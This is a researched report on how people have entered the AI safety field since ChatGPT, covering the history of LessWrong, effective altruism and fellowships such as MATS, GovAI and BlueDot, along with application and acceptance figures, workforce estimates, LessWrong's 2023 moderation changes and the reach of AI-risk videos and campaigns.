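# How newcomers have entered AI safety since ChatGPT

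## How people entered AI safety before ChatGPT, and what happened in 2022 and 2023

AI safety is the research, policy work and advocacy meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including the harm that would follow if people lost control of systems more capable than themselves. Technical researchers study how to make a model pursue the aims its developers intend (alignment), how to understand what happens inside it (interpretability) and how to test it for dangerous abilities. Others work on law, standards and international agreements, which is usually called AI governance. A smaller group runs the courses, fellowships, student groups and events that bring people into the field and train them, which is called capacity-building or field-building.

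After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, applications to AI safety courses, fellowships and jobs rose much faster than the number of places. An entrant is someone who has begun one of these, so where places are scarce, applications can triple while the number of entrants barely changes.

### The older route

Before ChatGPT, people mostly came across the arguments for AI safety on a few websites and in a few books. In November 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson started a group blog, Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky founded the forum LessWrong in March 2009 and seeded it with his own posts from the blog, according to EA Forum's *LessWrong*. The forum's stated subject was human rationality, but its readers also came across a good deal about dangerous AI. His essays there became known as the Sequences. He also wrote a long piece of fan fiction, "Harry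 Potter and the Methods of Rationality", and some of its readers were still at school. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published "Superintelligence", which argued that a machine much smarter than humans could escape their control. Activity on LessWrong fell so far in 2015 and 2016 that some people declared the site dead, and it recovered only after a new team relaunched it in 2017, according to *A Brief History of LessWrong*.

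Many readers then met like-minded people through effective altruism (EA), a movement that looks for the ways to do the most good and has long steered people and money to AI safety. Ben Todd and William MacAskill founded one of its early organisations, the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, in July 2011. According to the EA Forum's *80,000 Hours*, the organisation at first promoted "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary, but from about 2015 it turned towards careers in research, advocacy and policy. It now offers a podcast, a job board and one-to-one advice, all free. There were also local EA groups, especially at universities, and later student groups devoted to AI safety alone.

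People who wanted to go further had few programmes to choose from. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs online AI safety courses, began as reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021 and had 400 participants in its 2022 course, according to its *About us*. Its founders spun it out of Cambridge Effective Altruism as a separate organisation in August 2022. Their next alignment course, planned for February 2023, had eight weeks of reading and small online discussion groups, then a four-week project, at about four hours a week. Richard Ngo, then on OpenAI's governance team, had designed the curriculum. The organisers most wanted software engineers and students of technical subjects, but expected a quarter to a half of the participants to come from other backgrounds.

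MATS, now a large research fellowship based in Berkeley and London, was even smaller then. Stanford students started it under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, and the foundation Open Philanthropy was supporting it by April 2022. MATS's *Summer 2022* describes the first full-scale round, which had 31 fellows and 7 mentors and ran for five weeks online and then eight in Berkeley.

In early 2026, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) collected for *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* several examples of careers that combined these routes. Ryan Kidd read the Harry Potter story and LessWrong in high school in the 2000s or 2010s, but didn't conclude that human-level AI was near. He returned to the idea through effective altruism around 2020, while doing a physics doctorate and helping to run the EA group at the University of Queensland. He took the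 first AI Safety Fundamentals course (the course that BlueDot later ran), was turned down by two research institutes, joined the MATS pilot, and has co-led MATS since late 2022. Someone gave Marius Hobbhahn *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He trained in machine learning so that he could work on AI safety, began safety research in 2022 on a personal grant, went through MATS in early 2023, and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

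The grantmaker admits to cherry-picking these stories, and Coefficient Giving funds many of the programmes that appear in them.

Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey gives a broader picture, with some of the same bias. Between September and November, Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people whom its staff and advisers had chosen as promising. Most worked on, or were interested in, problems that affect the long-term future, of which AI was only one. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) describes an unusually academic group, in which 61% had studied at one of fifteen leading universities and 39% held or were working towards a doctorate. Half had first heard of EA or related ideas by age 20. The most common introduction was through a friend, partner or relative, and only about 2% mentioned a podcast.

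When Open Philanthropy asked what had helped these people most, 80,000 Hours, EA groups, and the works of Bostrom and Yudkowsky ranked near the top on several measures. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received between 40% and 55% of the credit given to groups. But Rose points out in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the respondents were almost all success stories, because anyone the same books and groups had put off would not have been invited.

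A similar survey in 2023 had 329 respondents and mainly reflects influences from 2020 to 2022. When respondents listed their top four influences without prompting, 25% named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 11% named Yudkowsky's writing. So even before ChatGPT had much time to influence people, the texts were only part of what brought them into the field, and probably the smaller part.

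### Six months of news

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, letting anyone with an internet connection try a capable language model. OpenAI (2022) presented it as a free research preview, meant to gather feedback on its strengths and weaknesses, and warned that it sometimes wrote plausible nonsense. The launch post was not about extinction or loss of control.

The argument about danger reached the news the following spring, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It has 31,810 signatures. The institute dates the letter 22 March, although Yudkowsky wrote on 29 March that it had come out that day. Akhil (2023) announced it on 31 March in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, which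 had more than 25,000 subscribers. The institute now advertises more than 70,000.

Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades writing mainly for a small online readership, had not signed the letter. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME on 29 March, he argued that the letter asked for too little. He wrote that building superhuman AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth, and that governments should halt large training runs worldwide and indefinitely. He said they should even be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A commenter on a forum copy of the article noted that it had come up at a White House press briefing.

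Geoffrey Hinton was harder to place in any camp. He had done much of the groundwork for modern neural networks, and on 1 May 2023 he said on Twitter that he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) lists his worries, including convincing fake images and text, lost jobs and misuse by bad actors. He also no longer thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more.

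On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The same day, Roose reported in the New York Times that more than 350 people had signed (*A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, 2023).

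Some of this publicity came from inside the field. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, and the Center for AI Safety lists field-building as part of its mission. The pause letter's notes cite "Superintelligence" and a paper by Ngo, who had designed the Cambridge course. A newcomer who first read about AI risk in a newspaper that spring may well have been reading the older field's arguments, so "the media" and "the community" are less separate as causes than they sound.

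### What the field had ready

*How did the AI Safety talent pipeline come to work so well?* (Acelas, 2025) gives a history that many people in the field would probably recognise. Before 2016, writers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky established why the problem mattered and what work might help. From about 2016 to 2021, their most engaged supporters took up that work. Acelas concedes that much of their early research may have had little direct effect, but they gained skills, built organisations and learned to run programmes. When AI drew wide attention from 2022, the field could turn interested people into workers because it already had the arguments and the programmes.

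Acelas calls this account naive and simplified, and asks readers what is missing from it. The dates support its central point, since MATS had run its first full round and BlueDot had become an independent organisation months before ChatGPT came out. But "ready" overstates the condition they were in. BlueDot Impact says that at the start of 2023 its courses sat on a static web page, staff needed five to ten minutes to move one student to another discussion group, and nobody knew whether students were doing the reading. It did no marketing and relied entirely on word of mouth. It could launch a course only every four or five months, but by the end of that year it could start one every month with the same number of staff.

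The pipeline into AI safety was narrow, and its managers were rebuilding it while the new interest arrived. It is unclear from this history how much of that interest the programmes created and how much arose without them. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker, judging from the many careers they see rather than from a count, has the impression that many more people came to the work through effective altruism before 2023, and that people now more often meet AI safety directly.

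### First exposure, referral source and decisive influence

"How did you get into AI safety?" can be a question about three things that people often confuse. First exposure is where a person first encountered the idea that advanced AI could be dangerous. A referral source is an applicant's answer when a programme asks "How did you hear about us?" A decisive influence is whatever the person says most shaped their decision to work in the field.

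Catherine Brewer, who now makes grants in AI governance at Coefficient Giving, is an example of how much the answers can differ. She found 80,000 Hours while searching online for career advice, became interested in AI safety by arguing with friends from the Oxford EA group, and applied to a summer fellowship because someone in the group said to. A later fellowship at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, helped her even more. An application form would have recorded only the person who recommended the summer fellowship. Kidd came across Yudkowsky's ideas through the Harry Potter story years before anything else on his list, yet he ranks the story fourth in importance, behind his university group, a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord and a workshop in Berkeley.

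Survey data also show a gap between how people first hear of effective altruism and what gets them involved. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 12.8% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours, but 50.7% said the organisation had been important in getting them involved. These figures are about joining EA rather than AI safety, but a news story, a video or a course could easily influence many more people than it introduces to AI safety.

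Even one of these measures can be hard to interpret. If a friend mentioned the Harry Potter story to someone who loved it and went on to spend months on LessWrong, Rose attributed the case to the story, not the friend, though he admitted that the distinction might be ill-advised. When he counted every first exposure that involved a personal contact in any way, the share was 36%, about ten percentage points higher than under his stricter rule. Missing answers are another problem. In one of its user surveys, 80,000 Hours noted that many people had missed the question about how they first heard of it, possibly because of a glitch in the form.

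People give three explanations for the surge after ChatGPT. The first is that news, video and social media introduced millions of people to AI risk, and a small fraction of them looked for something to do about it. The second is that people still come in much as Kidd and Brewer did, through personal contacts, student groups and courses, but in larger numbers. The third is that funders paid for more places, jobs and advertising, which brought in more applications. The effect of the media should be clearest in data on first exposures, that of advertising in referral sources, and that of friends and courses in decisive influences, so the choice of measure can strongly affect which explanation seems best supported.

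## How many more people applied, and how many places there were

Applications to the research fellowship MATS grew more than twentyfold between summer 2022 and summer 2026, while places grew about fourfold. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, according to a comment by its co-leader, Ryan Kidd, under his essay *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). That round had 31 fellows, so there must have been just under 100 applicants. For summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied for 120 places.

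But MATS was tiny when that growth began. In at least one other programme, the number of places has recently grown faster than the number of applications. Some of the growth in applications everywhere comes from the same people applying more often.

### MATS, round by round

Applications to MATS rose in jumps. The program had 461 applicants for summer 2023, according to the *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, about five times as many as a year earlier. Drew, Kidd and colleagues report 429 for the following winter in the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (2024), even though AI risk had been in the news since spring 2023. For summer 2024, MATS received 1,184 completed applications, according to its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* That was nearly three times the winter figure and came more than a year after ChatGPT's release.

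Part of that second jump may come from a change in the application process. In winter 2023–24 people applied to particular mentors, some of whom set long tasks. Neel Nanda, who supervises interpretability research, asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem. People who were unwilling to do that may never have been counted. By summer 2026 the first step was a general form, and anyone who submitted it counted as an applicant.

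Acceptance rates also depend heavily on the stage at which applicants are counted. MATS made 126 offers for summer 2026, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Those offers went to 5.7% of the 2,203 people who applied, 6.3% of the 1,991 who passed the first screen, and 15.7% of the 804 who reached the final stage. The last figure is almost the same as the 15% that MATS reported for both of its 2023 rounds, so someone comparing "acceptance rates" from two MATS documents could easily conclude, wrongly, that nothing had changed.

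The same problem makes it hard to tell whether applications levelled off in 2026. Kidd says MATS accepted 4.3% of first-stage applicants for summer 2025, and about 7% of those who completed all the stages. MATS counted 1,454 completed applications for that round, so it accepted about 100 fellows, which implies about 2,300 first-stage applicants. Because both percentages are rounded, the number could be anywhere from about 2,200 to 2,600. The summer 2026 figure, 2,203 applicants, is at the bottom of that range.

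About as many people finished the first MATS application form for summer 2026 as for summer 2025, though this is a rough estimate from two rounded percentages in a comment thread. MATS describes the pool as having grown substantially, and its table shows completed applications rising by 52%, from 1,454 to 2,210 (MATS elsewhere uses 2,203, which excludes seven duplicates). But those two totals don't seem to count the same thing. Comparing first forms is fairer because the 2026 total includes everyone who finished the first form, while the 2025 total, if it is the one behind Kidd's 7%, leaves out people who dropped out at a later stage.

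If applications were flat, the acceptance rate rose from 4.3% to 5.7% because MATS had more places. MATS is also moving to three fellowships a year, according to the *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announcement. If every round had 120 places, the yearly total would rise from 240 to 360. Yearly applications would probably rise too, even if no individual round attracted more people.

The number of people MATS admits has depended on the quality of applicants as well as on its capacity. In 2023 it was short of money and mentors' time, and cutting the fellows' stipend from $40 to $30 an hour let it take about 18 more people that winter. But its staff wrote that they would rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one, and in summer 2023 one mentor took nobody because no application met their standard. MATS has also become more selective about mentors. According to Kidd, it accepted every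 would-be mentor in summer 2022 and 27% for winter 2026.

### Other programmes

GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports the largest number of applications, with 9,700 in 2024 and 18,000 in 2025. GovAI hosted 81 people on its three-month fellowships in 2025, an increase of 125%, which implies 36 in 2024. Places therefore grew faster than applications, and the acceptance rate rose from about 0.37% to 0.45%, though about 17,900 applications still failed in 2025. The director's note in the same report gives 74 fellows for 2025, in which case the rate still rose, but only slightly.

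GovAI's figure of 18,000 applications is hard to compare with the MATS figures for two reasons. It appears in a passage about the fellowships, but GovAI doesn't make clear whether it includes applications for anything else. GovAI also ran three fellowship rounds in 2025, compared with two in 2024, so someone who applied to all three rounds in 2025 would have been counted three times. GovAI plans to host about 100 fellows in 2026.

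The number of places has grown quickly at SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, a three-month programme in which people work part-time and online with a mentor. SPAR offered 46 projects in spring 2025 (*Apply now to SPAR*) and more than 130 a year later (*SPAR Spring 2026*). One project can take several people. Kidd wrote in late 2025 that SPAR's latest round had accepted about 300 people, roughly three times as many as MATS, and pointed out that a programme grows more easily if it is remote and part-time and pays no stipends. A blogger who took part that autumn, yeedrag, put the acceptance rate at around 18%. If both figures are right, about 1,700 people applied, but neither figure comes from SPAR.

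BlueDot Impact grew from 400 participants in 2022 to 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and had trained more than 10,000 people in total by 2026. The figures for 2022 to 2024 look yearly, but BlueDot doesn't label them. Either way, a beginner's course became much easier to supply than a mentor. These figures are a poor measure of demand because they exclude people BlueDot turned away.

The Lateral Workshop, a three-day event for experienced professionals moving into AI safety, received more than 700 applications for its first round, in 2026. Jacob, one of the organisers, writes that the team expanded the workshop because the applicants were better than expected, but still rejected most of them, including some top candidates they had no room for.

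| Programme and round | Applications | Places | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2022 | about 95 (implied) | 31 | 33% |
| MATS, summer 2023 | 461 | 69 in training, 60 in research | 15% |
| MATS, winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 | 15% |
| MATS, summer 2024 | 1,184 completed | – | – |
| MATS, winter 2024–25 | 878 completed | – | – |
| MATS, summer 2025 | about 2,300 first forms (implied); 1,454 completed | about 100 (implied) | 4.3% of first forms; about 7% of completed |
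| MATS, winter 2025–26 | 1,296 completed | – | – |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 2,203 first forms | about 120 (126 offers) | 5.7% |
| GovAI fellowships, 2024 | 9,700 | 36 (implied) | 0.37% |
| GovAI fellowships, 2025 | 18,000 | 81 | 0.45% |
| SPAR, autumn 2025 | – | about 300 | about 18% (participant's figure) |
| BlueDot courses, 2022 | – | 400 | – |
| BlueDot courses, 2023 | – | 900 | – |
| BlueDot courses, 2024 | – | 3,500 | – |
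| Lateral Workshop, 2026 | over 700 | – | under 50% |

A lower acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean a programme is harder to get into, because a short application form attracts people who are only mildly interested, and their applications push the rate down. yeedrag spent 22 hours applying to MATS and didn't get in, but got into ERA, another in-person fellowship, after spending three and a half hours on the application. yeedrag believes that ERA made offers to about 1% of its applicants.

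### From fellowships to jobs

Kidd says applications to MATS from would-be fellows grow by a factor of 1.8 a year and those from would-be mentors by 2.2, while "deployed research talent" grows by only 1.25. He doesn't explain how he calculated these rates or define "deployed research talent", which presumably means people who go on to do research. The rate for fellows matches the increase from 461 applicants in summer 2023 to 1,454 completed applications in summer 2025, a factor of just under 1.8 a year. The rate for deployed talent is close to the growth in MATS's own places, which doubled from 60 to 120 between the summers of 2023 and 2026, a factor of 1.26 a year.

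After three years at Kidd's rates, there are almost six times as many applications but only about twice as many researchers, so applications per researcher triple. Kidd uses this to argue that the field needs more founders and more training programmes. He runs a training programme himself, acknowledges the conflict of interest, and describes the essay as mostly "hot takes". If applications to MATS really were flat between the summers of 2025 and 2026, his yearly growth factor of 1.8 for applications is already out of date.

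Stephen McAleese estimated that the whole AI safety field grew from about 400 full-time workers in 2022 to about 1,100 in September 2025, or 40% a year, well above Kidd's 25%. Most of the difference comes from policy, governance and advocacy, where McAleese's count rose from 100 to 500. His count of technical workers doubled from 300 to 600, or 26% a year, almost the same as Kidd's rate. Since MATS has mainly trained technical researchers, the two estimates agree better than they first appear to.

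McAleese listed organisations he found with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, Google's AI research tool. He then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked full-time on AI safety. For broad policy institutes, he guessed what share of the staff to include. He estimated that 645 people worked at 70 technical organisations, 620 of them at organisations still active in 2025, and that 489 worked at 45 other organisations.

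A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley, objected that this counts only people at AI safety organisations and leaves out academics and others who do the same work without using the label. The commenter thought these omissions outweighed any overcounting. Many Chinese groups were missing too, and the commenter's own centre was listed with 10 people when it should have had about 18. Another reader said dozens more organisations did at least some work on AI safety. But a commenter from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought that centre had been overcounted. McAleese had listed 25 people there, but only perhaps a quarter of its work was specifically about the risks of advanced AI.

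The list also mistakenly includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 workers and once with 40. It gives MATS 20 workers, which can't include its fellows, so it mostly leaves out people in the middle of a fellowship.

The estimate of 1,100 is probably too low. The growth rate is less certain, because some of the apparent growth since 2022 may come from a second search, with better tools, finding organisations that the first one missed. McAleese's earlier model had predicted 484 technical workers for 2025, and he found 620.

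If the workforce was 1,100 and grew by 40% a year, it would add about 440 people in the next twelve months. MATS alone had 2,203 applicants for a single round. Even if the true workforce was twice as large, it would add only about 880 people, still far fewer than applied for that round. This suggests that the shortage of places continues after training, though it doesn't measure unemployment among would-be safety researchers, because some applicants don't want a job straight away and people also enter the field without a fellowship.

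### How many people are behind the applications

All of these totals count applications, and one person can send many. yeedrag applied to seven programmes for about the same season: SPAR, MATS, an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and the MARS, Astra, ERA and LASR fellowships. This took about 60 hours by yeedrag's own count, even with reused answers. Most fellowships ask similar questions, so yeedrag advises polishing the answers for MATS and copying them into the other forms. Astra, run by the Berkeley research centre Constellation, also accepts the coding-test score and references that an applicant has already given to MATS.

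If every programme published its totals, adding them up would count yeedrag as seven applicants. If the average number of applications per person went from two to four, total applications would double even if nobody new became interested in AI safety. That average has very likely risen since 2022, because there are now more programmes to apply to. How much it has risen and how much of the surge it accounts for are unknown.

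Multiple applications also make the field look harder to enter than it is. If decisions were independent, someone who applied to seven programmes that each accept 8% of applicants would have a 44% chance of at least one offer. Because programmes look for many of the same strengths, the real chance is lower for a typical applicant and higher for a strong one. yeedrag received offers from SPAR, Astra and ERA, and withdrew from the last round at LASR after accepting Astra's.

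People also apply to the same programme more than once. In summer 2026, 569 of MATS's applicants, about 26%, said they had applied in an earlier round, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. The five rounds from summer 2024 to summer 2026 drew about 7,000 applications, a total that counts many people more than once. Repeat applications can't explain most of the growth in applications to MATS, however, because 1,633 people in the summer 2026 round said they were applying for the first time, three and a half times the entire pool of summer 2023. Some of them will have applied to other programmes before.

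AI tools have made applications easier to write. MATS barred applicants from using them in summer 2026 unless a particular test or form allowed it, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. It then ran the written answers through a detector called Pangram, which flagged at least one answer from 772 of the 2,104 people whose text it could analyse, or 37%. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* warns that the detector makes mistakes, especially with people who write in a second language and use AI only to edit. Pangram flagged about 22% of answers to the question that nearly everyone answered, and about half of the answers to the two questions on technical governance.

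Many of the people whose answers Pangram flagged might have applied without AI and just spent longer on it, so widespread use of AI doesn't prove that it increased the number of applications. To find out whether it did, a programme would need to know how many forms each person sent before and after the tools became good, or compare a round that asked for typed answers with one that asked for something harder to automate. ERA already asks applicants who pass its first stage to record spoken answers after 30 seconds' thought, but by then it has already counted them as applicants.

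Counting distinct people would be fairly simple if the programmes cooperated. The Common App, a shared form for applying to American universities, counts applicants separately from applications each year. Its *End-of-season report, 2024–2025* (2025) gives 1,498,199 distinct first-year applicants to 1,097 member institutions. AI safety programmes have no common form, but they could match their lists by email address, scrambling the addresses first so that no programme saw another's applicants. This method would double-count people who used two addresses.

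MATS gives each applicant a personal ID and has used these IDs to remove duplicates within every round since summer 2024, at most 24 per round. It could also use them to count distinct people across all five rounds. MATS (2026) recommends tracking returning applicants by the round they first applied to and how they did, but MATS doesn't yet ask for this on its form. The obvious next step would be for MATS and Astra to match their applicant records, since they already share test scores and references. Without such a match, any programme could ask applicants how many other programmes they had applied to that year, and divide its total accordingly before adding it to the other programmes' totals.

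## The view that news, video and social media now bring people in

On this view, the surge in applications began outside the field. Since ChatGPT came out, AI has been in the news almost every week and on nearly everyone's phone. People can now get the argument that AI could escape human control from a newspaper, a podcast or a YouTube video without coming across LessWrong or effective altruism.

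The field is so small that only a tiny share of that audience has to act on the argument. In summer 2026, 1,633 people applied to MATS for the first time. A video about AI risk that 80,000 Hours released in July 2025 had 8.9 million views by that December. If about one view in 5,500 had led to an application, the video alone would account for all of those applicants. It almost certainly doesn't, but the low rate required makes it plausible that news, video and social media bring people in. It also makes the claim hard to check, because a survey of viewers would barely detect a rate that low.

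Some people in the older movement think it relied on its old channels for too long. Bella argues in *Bella's quick takes* that effective altruism took shape in the early 2010s, when people used the internet very differently, and that its calm, dry style competes poorly for attention today. Chana and Floyd give a similar reason in *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* (2025) for starting a YouTube channel after more than a decade of newsletters, articles and very long podcasts.

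Application totals can't settle whether this view is right, because people rarely change careers within months of reading an article. Marius Hobbhahn took about seven years to get from "Superintelligence" to safety research. Someone who first read about the danger in spring 2023 could easily have waited until 2024 or 2025 to apply, so the view could be right even though MATS applications dipped in winter 2023–24. LessWrong's moderators watched newcomers arrive, so their observations are helpful here.

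### LessWrong in the spring of 2023

In early April 2023, days after TIME published Yudkowsky's article, LessWrong's moderators announced that they would be stricter with new users. According to *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, many new users wanted to discuss AI and had no particular attachment to the forum's standards of argument. The moderators had noticed this trend for a few years, but it had become much more extreme in the past few months. Traffic had doubled in a year. Some newcomers arrived from the TIME article and told regular users that they were a doomsday cult. One moderator thought this was a fairly reasonable reaction from someone who had read only the article.

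The moderators debated whether figures like these would grow twofold or fivefold by the end of the year. They attributed the rise in new users to AI's much higher profile, which brought people in through search engines and links from many other sites. Some first-time posters had held accounts for years and began posting because the subject now felt urgent.

Until then, the moderators had let through almost any first contribution that was earnest or reasonably well written, and voted down the ones they thought were poor. Now they hid a new user's comments until a moderator had approved the first one, and stopped people from voting until they had earned a little karma, a score that rises and falls with other users' votes. They also set a higher standard for posts about AI than for posts on other subjects, because there were so many. One moderator suggested that anyone whose post about AI didn't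 meet that standard should read for about 16 hours, spend four more thinking hard about one smaller question, and then try again.

LessWrong then introduced automatic limits, which were meant to slow people down without banning them. By late May a newcomer could write three comments a day and two posts a week until their karma reached 5, as a moderator explained under *Should Rational Animations invite viewers to read content on LessWrong?* (2023). A user whose score fell to −15 could comment only once every three days. In January 2025 LessWrong still had a default limit for users with less than 5 karma, according to *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*.

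The moderators also opened a public list of rejected posts and comments, usually with some indication of the reason. They knew they would make mistakes and wanted other users to be able to check that they weren't just rejecting people who disagreed with them. They considered turning away every question that a reader of "Superintelligence" wouldn't need to ask, but decided this went too far and sent people with such questions to open threads for beginners instead.

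That April, one of the moderators explained the reasoning. Unless moderators get better at judging newcomers, they can accept fewer bad ones only by rejecting more good ones. When few people arrive, it makes sense to be generous, because the regulars can absorb a few bad contributions. If ten times as many arrive, moderators have to reject more people who would have been good members, or bad contributions will swamp the site. So a surge of public interest can raise the standard each newcomer has to meet, much as it does at a fellowship with a fixed number of places.

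The same moderator worried that the new arrivals were also a worse fit on average. While LessWrong was obscure, people tended to find it through neighbouring blogs or AI research, so they were likely to share its interests. People who came because AI was in the news had not been selected in this way, so the moderators had to do more of the screening by hand. In *LW account restricted*, one moderator estimated that this work took a couple of person-hours a day and was increasing.

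This is good evidence that publicity changed who came, but it's only the moderators' impression of how people wrote on a forum, and a skilled engineer's first comment about AI risk might well be naive. One commenter, an academic, objected that many newcomers knew useful things the regulars didn't, and that a high bar would deter them. The commenter also found it funny that a community which resented academics for ignoring outsiders without credentials was now building its own barrier. A moderator replied that regulars can explain the basics to a few newcomers, but not when there are as many newcomers as regulars.

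People came to the rationalist forum because of the news, and moderators there told them to read the Sequences. The episode also makes it harder to treat the media and the older community as rival explanations for how newcomers arrive.

### An audience the forum wasn't sure it wanted

In May 2023 the owner of Rational Animations, a YouTube channel whose videos include adaptations of LessWrong essays, asked LessWrong's users whether the channel should start sending viewers to the forum. The owner had once promised never to advertise LessWrong aggressively, for fear of ruining it. But Open Philanthropy had suggested in conversation that an educational video does more good if viewers can easily read further, and a few of those readers might end up doing alignment research.

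LessWrong then had about 2,000 logged-in users a day and gained between 20 and 100 new users daily. Even 20 a day is more than 7,000 a year, while BlueDot's courses had 900 participants in 2023, so most people who opened a LessWrong account can't have gone on to take a BlueDot course.

The discussion also produced a rare estimate of how many viewers take any action. On a prediction market, where people bet on the answer to a question, the forecast was 679 new accounts from a video with a million views, or about one for every 1,500 views. The question assumed a very direct invitation spoken in the video, with links in three places, and the owner regarded the forecast as an upper bound for an ordinary video.

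The owner thought the forum could cope with that. The moderators were more cautious. They checked every first post by hand, and one pointed out that YouTube, unlike most sites that linked to LessWrong, doesn't select for people who read a lot. Another user suggested inviting only the viewers of a long, technical video with a lot of mathematics, because they would be a better fit. The owner liked the idea but put off trying it.

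### Videos before and after ChatGPT

Video was already helping people enter the field before ChatGPT. In June and July 2022, the host of a research podcast surveyed people interested in AI alignment about the resources they had used. Of the 99 people who gave ratings, about half had spent more than 30 minutes watching Robert Miles, who explains AI safety on YouTube. They rated his videos 2.7 out of 4 for usefulness, about the same as "Superintelligence" and the 80,000 Hours podcast, which both got 2.6.

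Paid alignment researchers also rated how likely they would be to recommend various resources to a newcomer. Miles's videos scored 3.4, second only to the AI Safety Fundamentals course at 3.7, on a scale where 4 meant at least an 80% chance of recommending it. People trying to enter the field gave the same two scores when asked what they would recommend to others like themselves.

The sample was small, and the Centre for Effective Altruism helped promote the survey, so it reached people who were already close to the field. It also asked what had been useful, not where people had first heard about AI risk. Still, respondents clearly valued Miles's work. In 2025, someone comparing AI safety channels asked about 50 people for their favourites, and everyone named Miles first. Another YouTuber claimed that a large share of people in the field say Miles brought them into it, and MATS has promoted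 its fellowship through Miles.

The newer videos have far larger audiences. The first long video on AI in Context, the 80,000 Hours channel, retells "AI 2027", a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which humans lose control of AI development within a few years. The team expected 15,000 to 50,000 views, but according to 80,000 Hours, the video got nearly two million in its first week. A second video, about an episode in which Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler, passed three million views.

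80,000 Hours sent the first video to the 500,000 people on its newsletter list, so some early viewers already knew the organisation. But the share of people who clicked on the video when YouTube showed it to them rose over time. The team took this to mean that strangers who came across it on YouTube liked it even more than newsletter readers did, as one would expect if the argument can now spread without the community.

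Much less is known about what those viewers did next. The average view of the "AI 2027" video lasted about ten minutes, and the video brought the channel about 197,000 subscribers. In a review that December, the team said it had no good data on who was watching or whether viewers changed their behaviour. It guessed that an hour of watching was worth between a three-hundredth and a third of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website.

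80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) reports career placements for the organisation's job board, but views for its videos. A survey of 91 organisations identified about 181 new placements that came from the job board. Visits to the website fell in 2025, mainly because 80,000 Hours had cut back its marketing for the newsletter. The two videos had more than 11 million views between them by December, but any traffic they sent to the site did not make up for the fall.

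### When viewers do act

Some videos get a measurable response, usually because they ask for one small thing. In May 2025 the YouTube channel Siliconversations showed viewers how to write to their political representatives in 17 seconds, using a tool from ControlAI, a British campaign group. According to *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), the video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views. That is at least one email for every 40 views, though one person may have sent several.

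ControlAI also worked with Rational Animations on a video that had 1.4 million views, about 18 times as many as the Siliconversations video, but it produced far fewer emails. The Siliconversations video was made to get people to write, which probably explains the difference. Views are a poor guide to action, even when the cause and the tool are the same. Sending an email also takes seconds, while a fellowship application can take days.

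ControlAI has mostly reached people through creators who already had an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the videos on ControlAI's own channel had just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration had 1.6 million. An episode it sponsored of the science show SciShow had 1.8 million. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, said there was a massive gap in public awareness and that people now get a big part of their information from new media. Because ControlAI paid to reach these audiences, the figures support the explanation based on money about as much as the one based on media.

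Sign-ups at PauseAI would be closer to entry into the field, since its volunteers do some of the field's advocacy. PauseAI is a volunteer movement that campaigns for an international halt to training the most powerful AI systems. Joep Meindertsma founded it in May 2023 and recruited the first members online. By September 2025 it had more than 600 members and chapters in 13 countries. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had just told listeners of Steven Bartlett's podcast that they could join groups like PauseAI if they wanted to act. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* credits an interview with Yampolskiy, probably the same one, with many sign-ups but gives no number.

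That month Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", a book for general readers about the danger of superhuman AI. PauseAI planned events around the book in several countries and thought the following weeks might be the biggest moment for public awareness since the pause letter. 80,000 Hours started making a video about the book. PauseAI should have been among the first to notice if the book brought people into the field.

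PauseAI has grown. *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026) reports that the chapter's largest protest a year earlier had drawn fewer than 50 people, and that it had since helped organise the largest AI protest in the world, with about 300. It expects more people to become aware of the risks and ready to act as AI improves. But PauseAI also received a grant from the Future of Life Institute in 2025 and advertised four paid jobs, so it's hard to say how much of the growth came from the book, the podcasts, the money or progress in AI.

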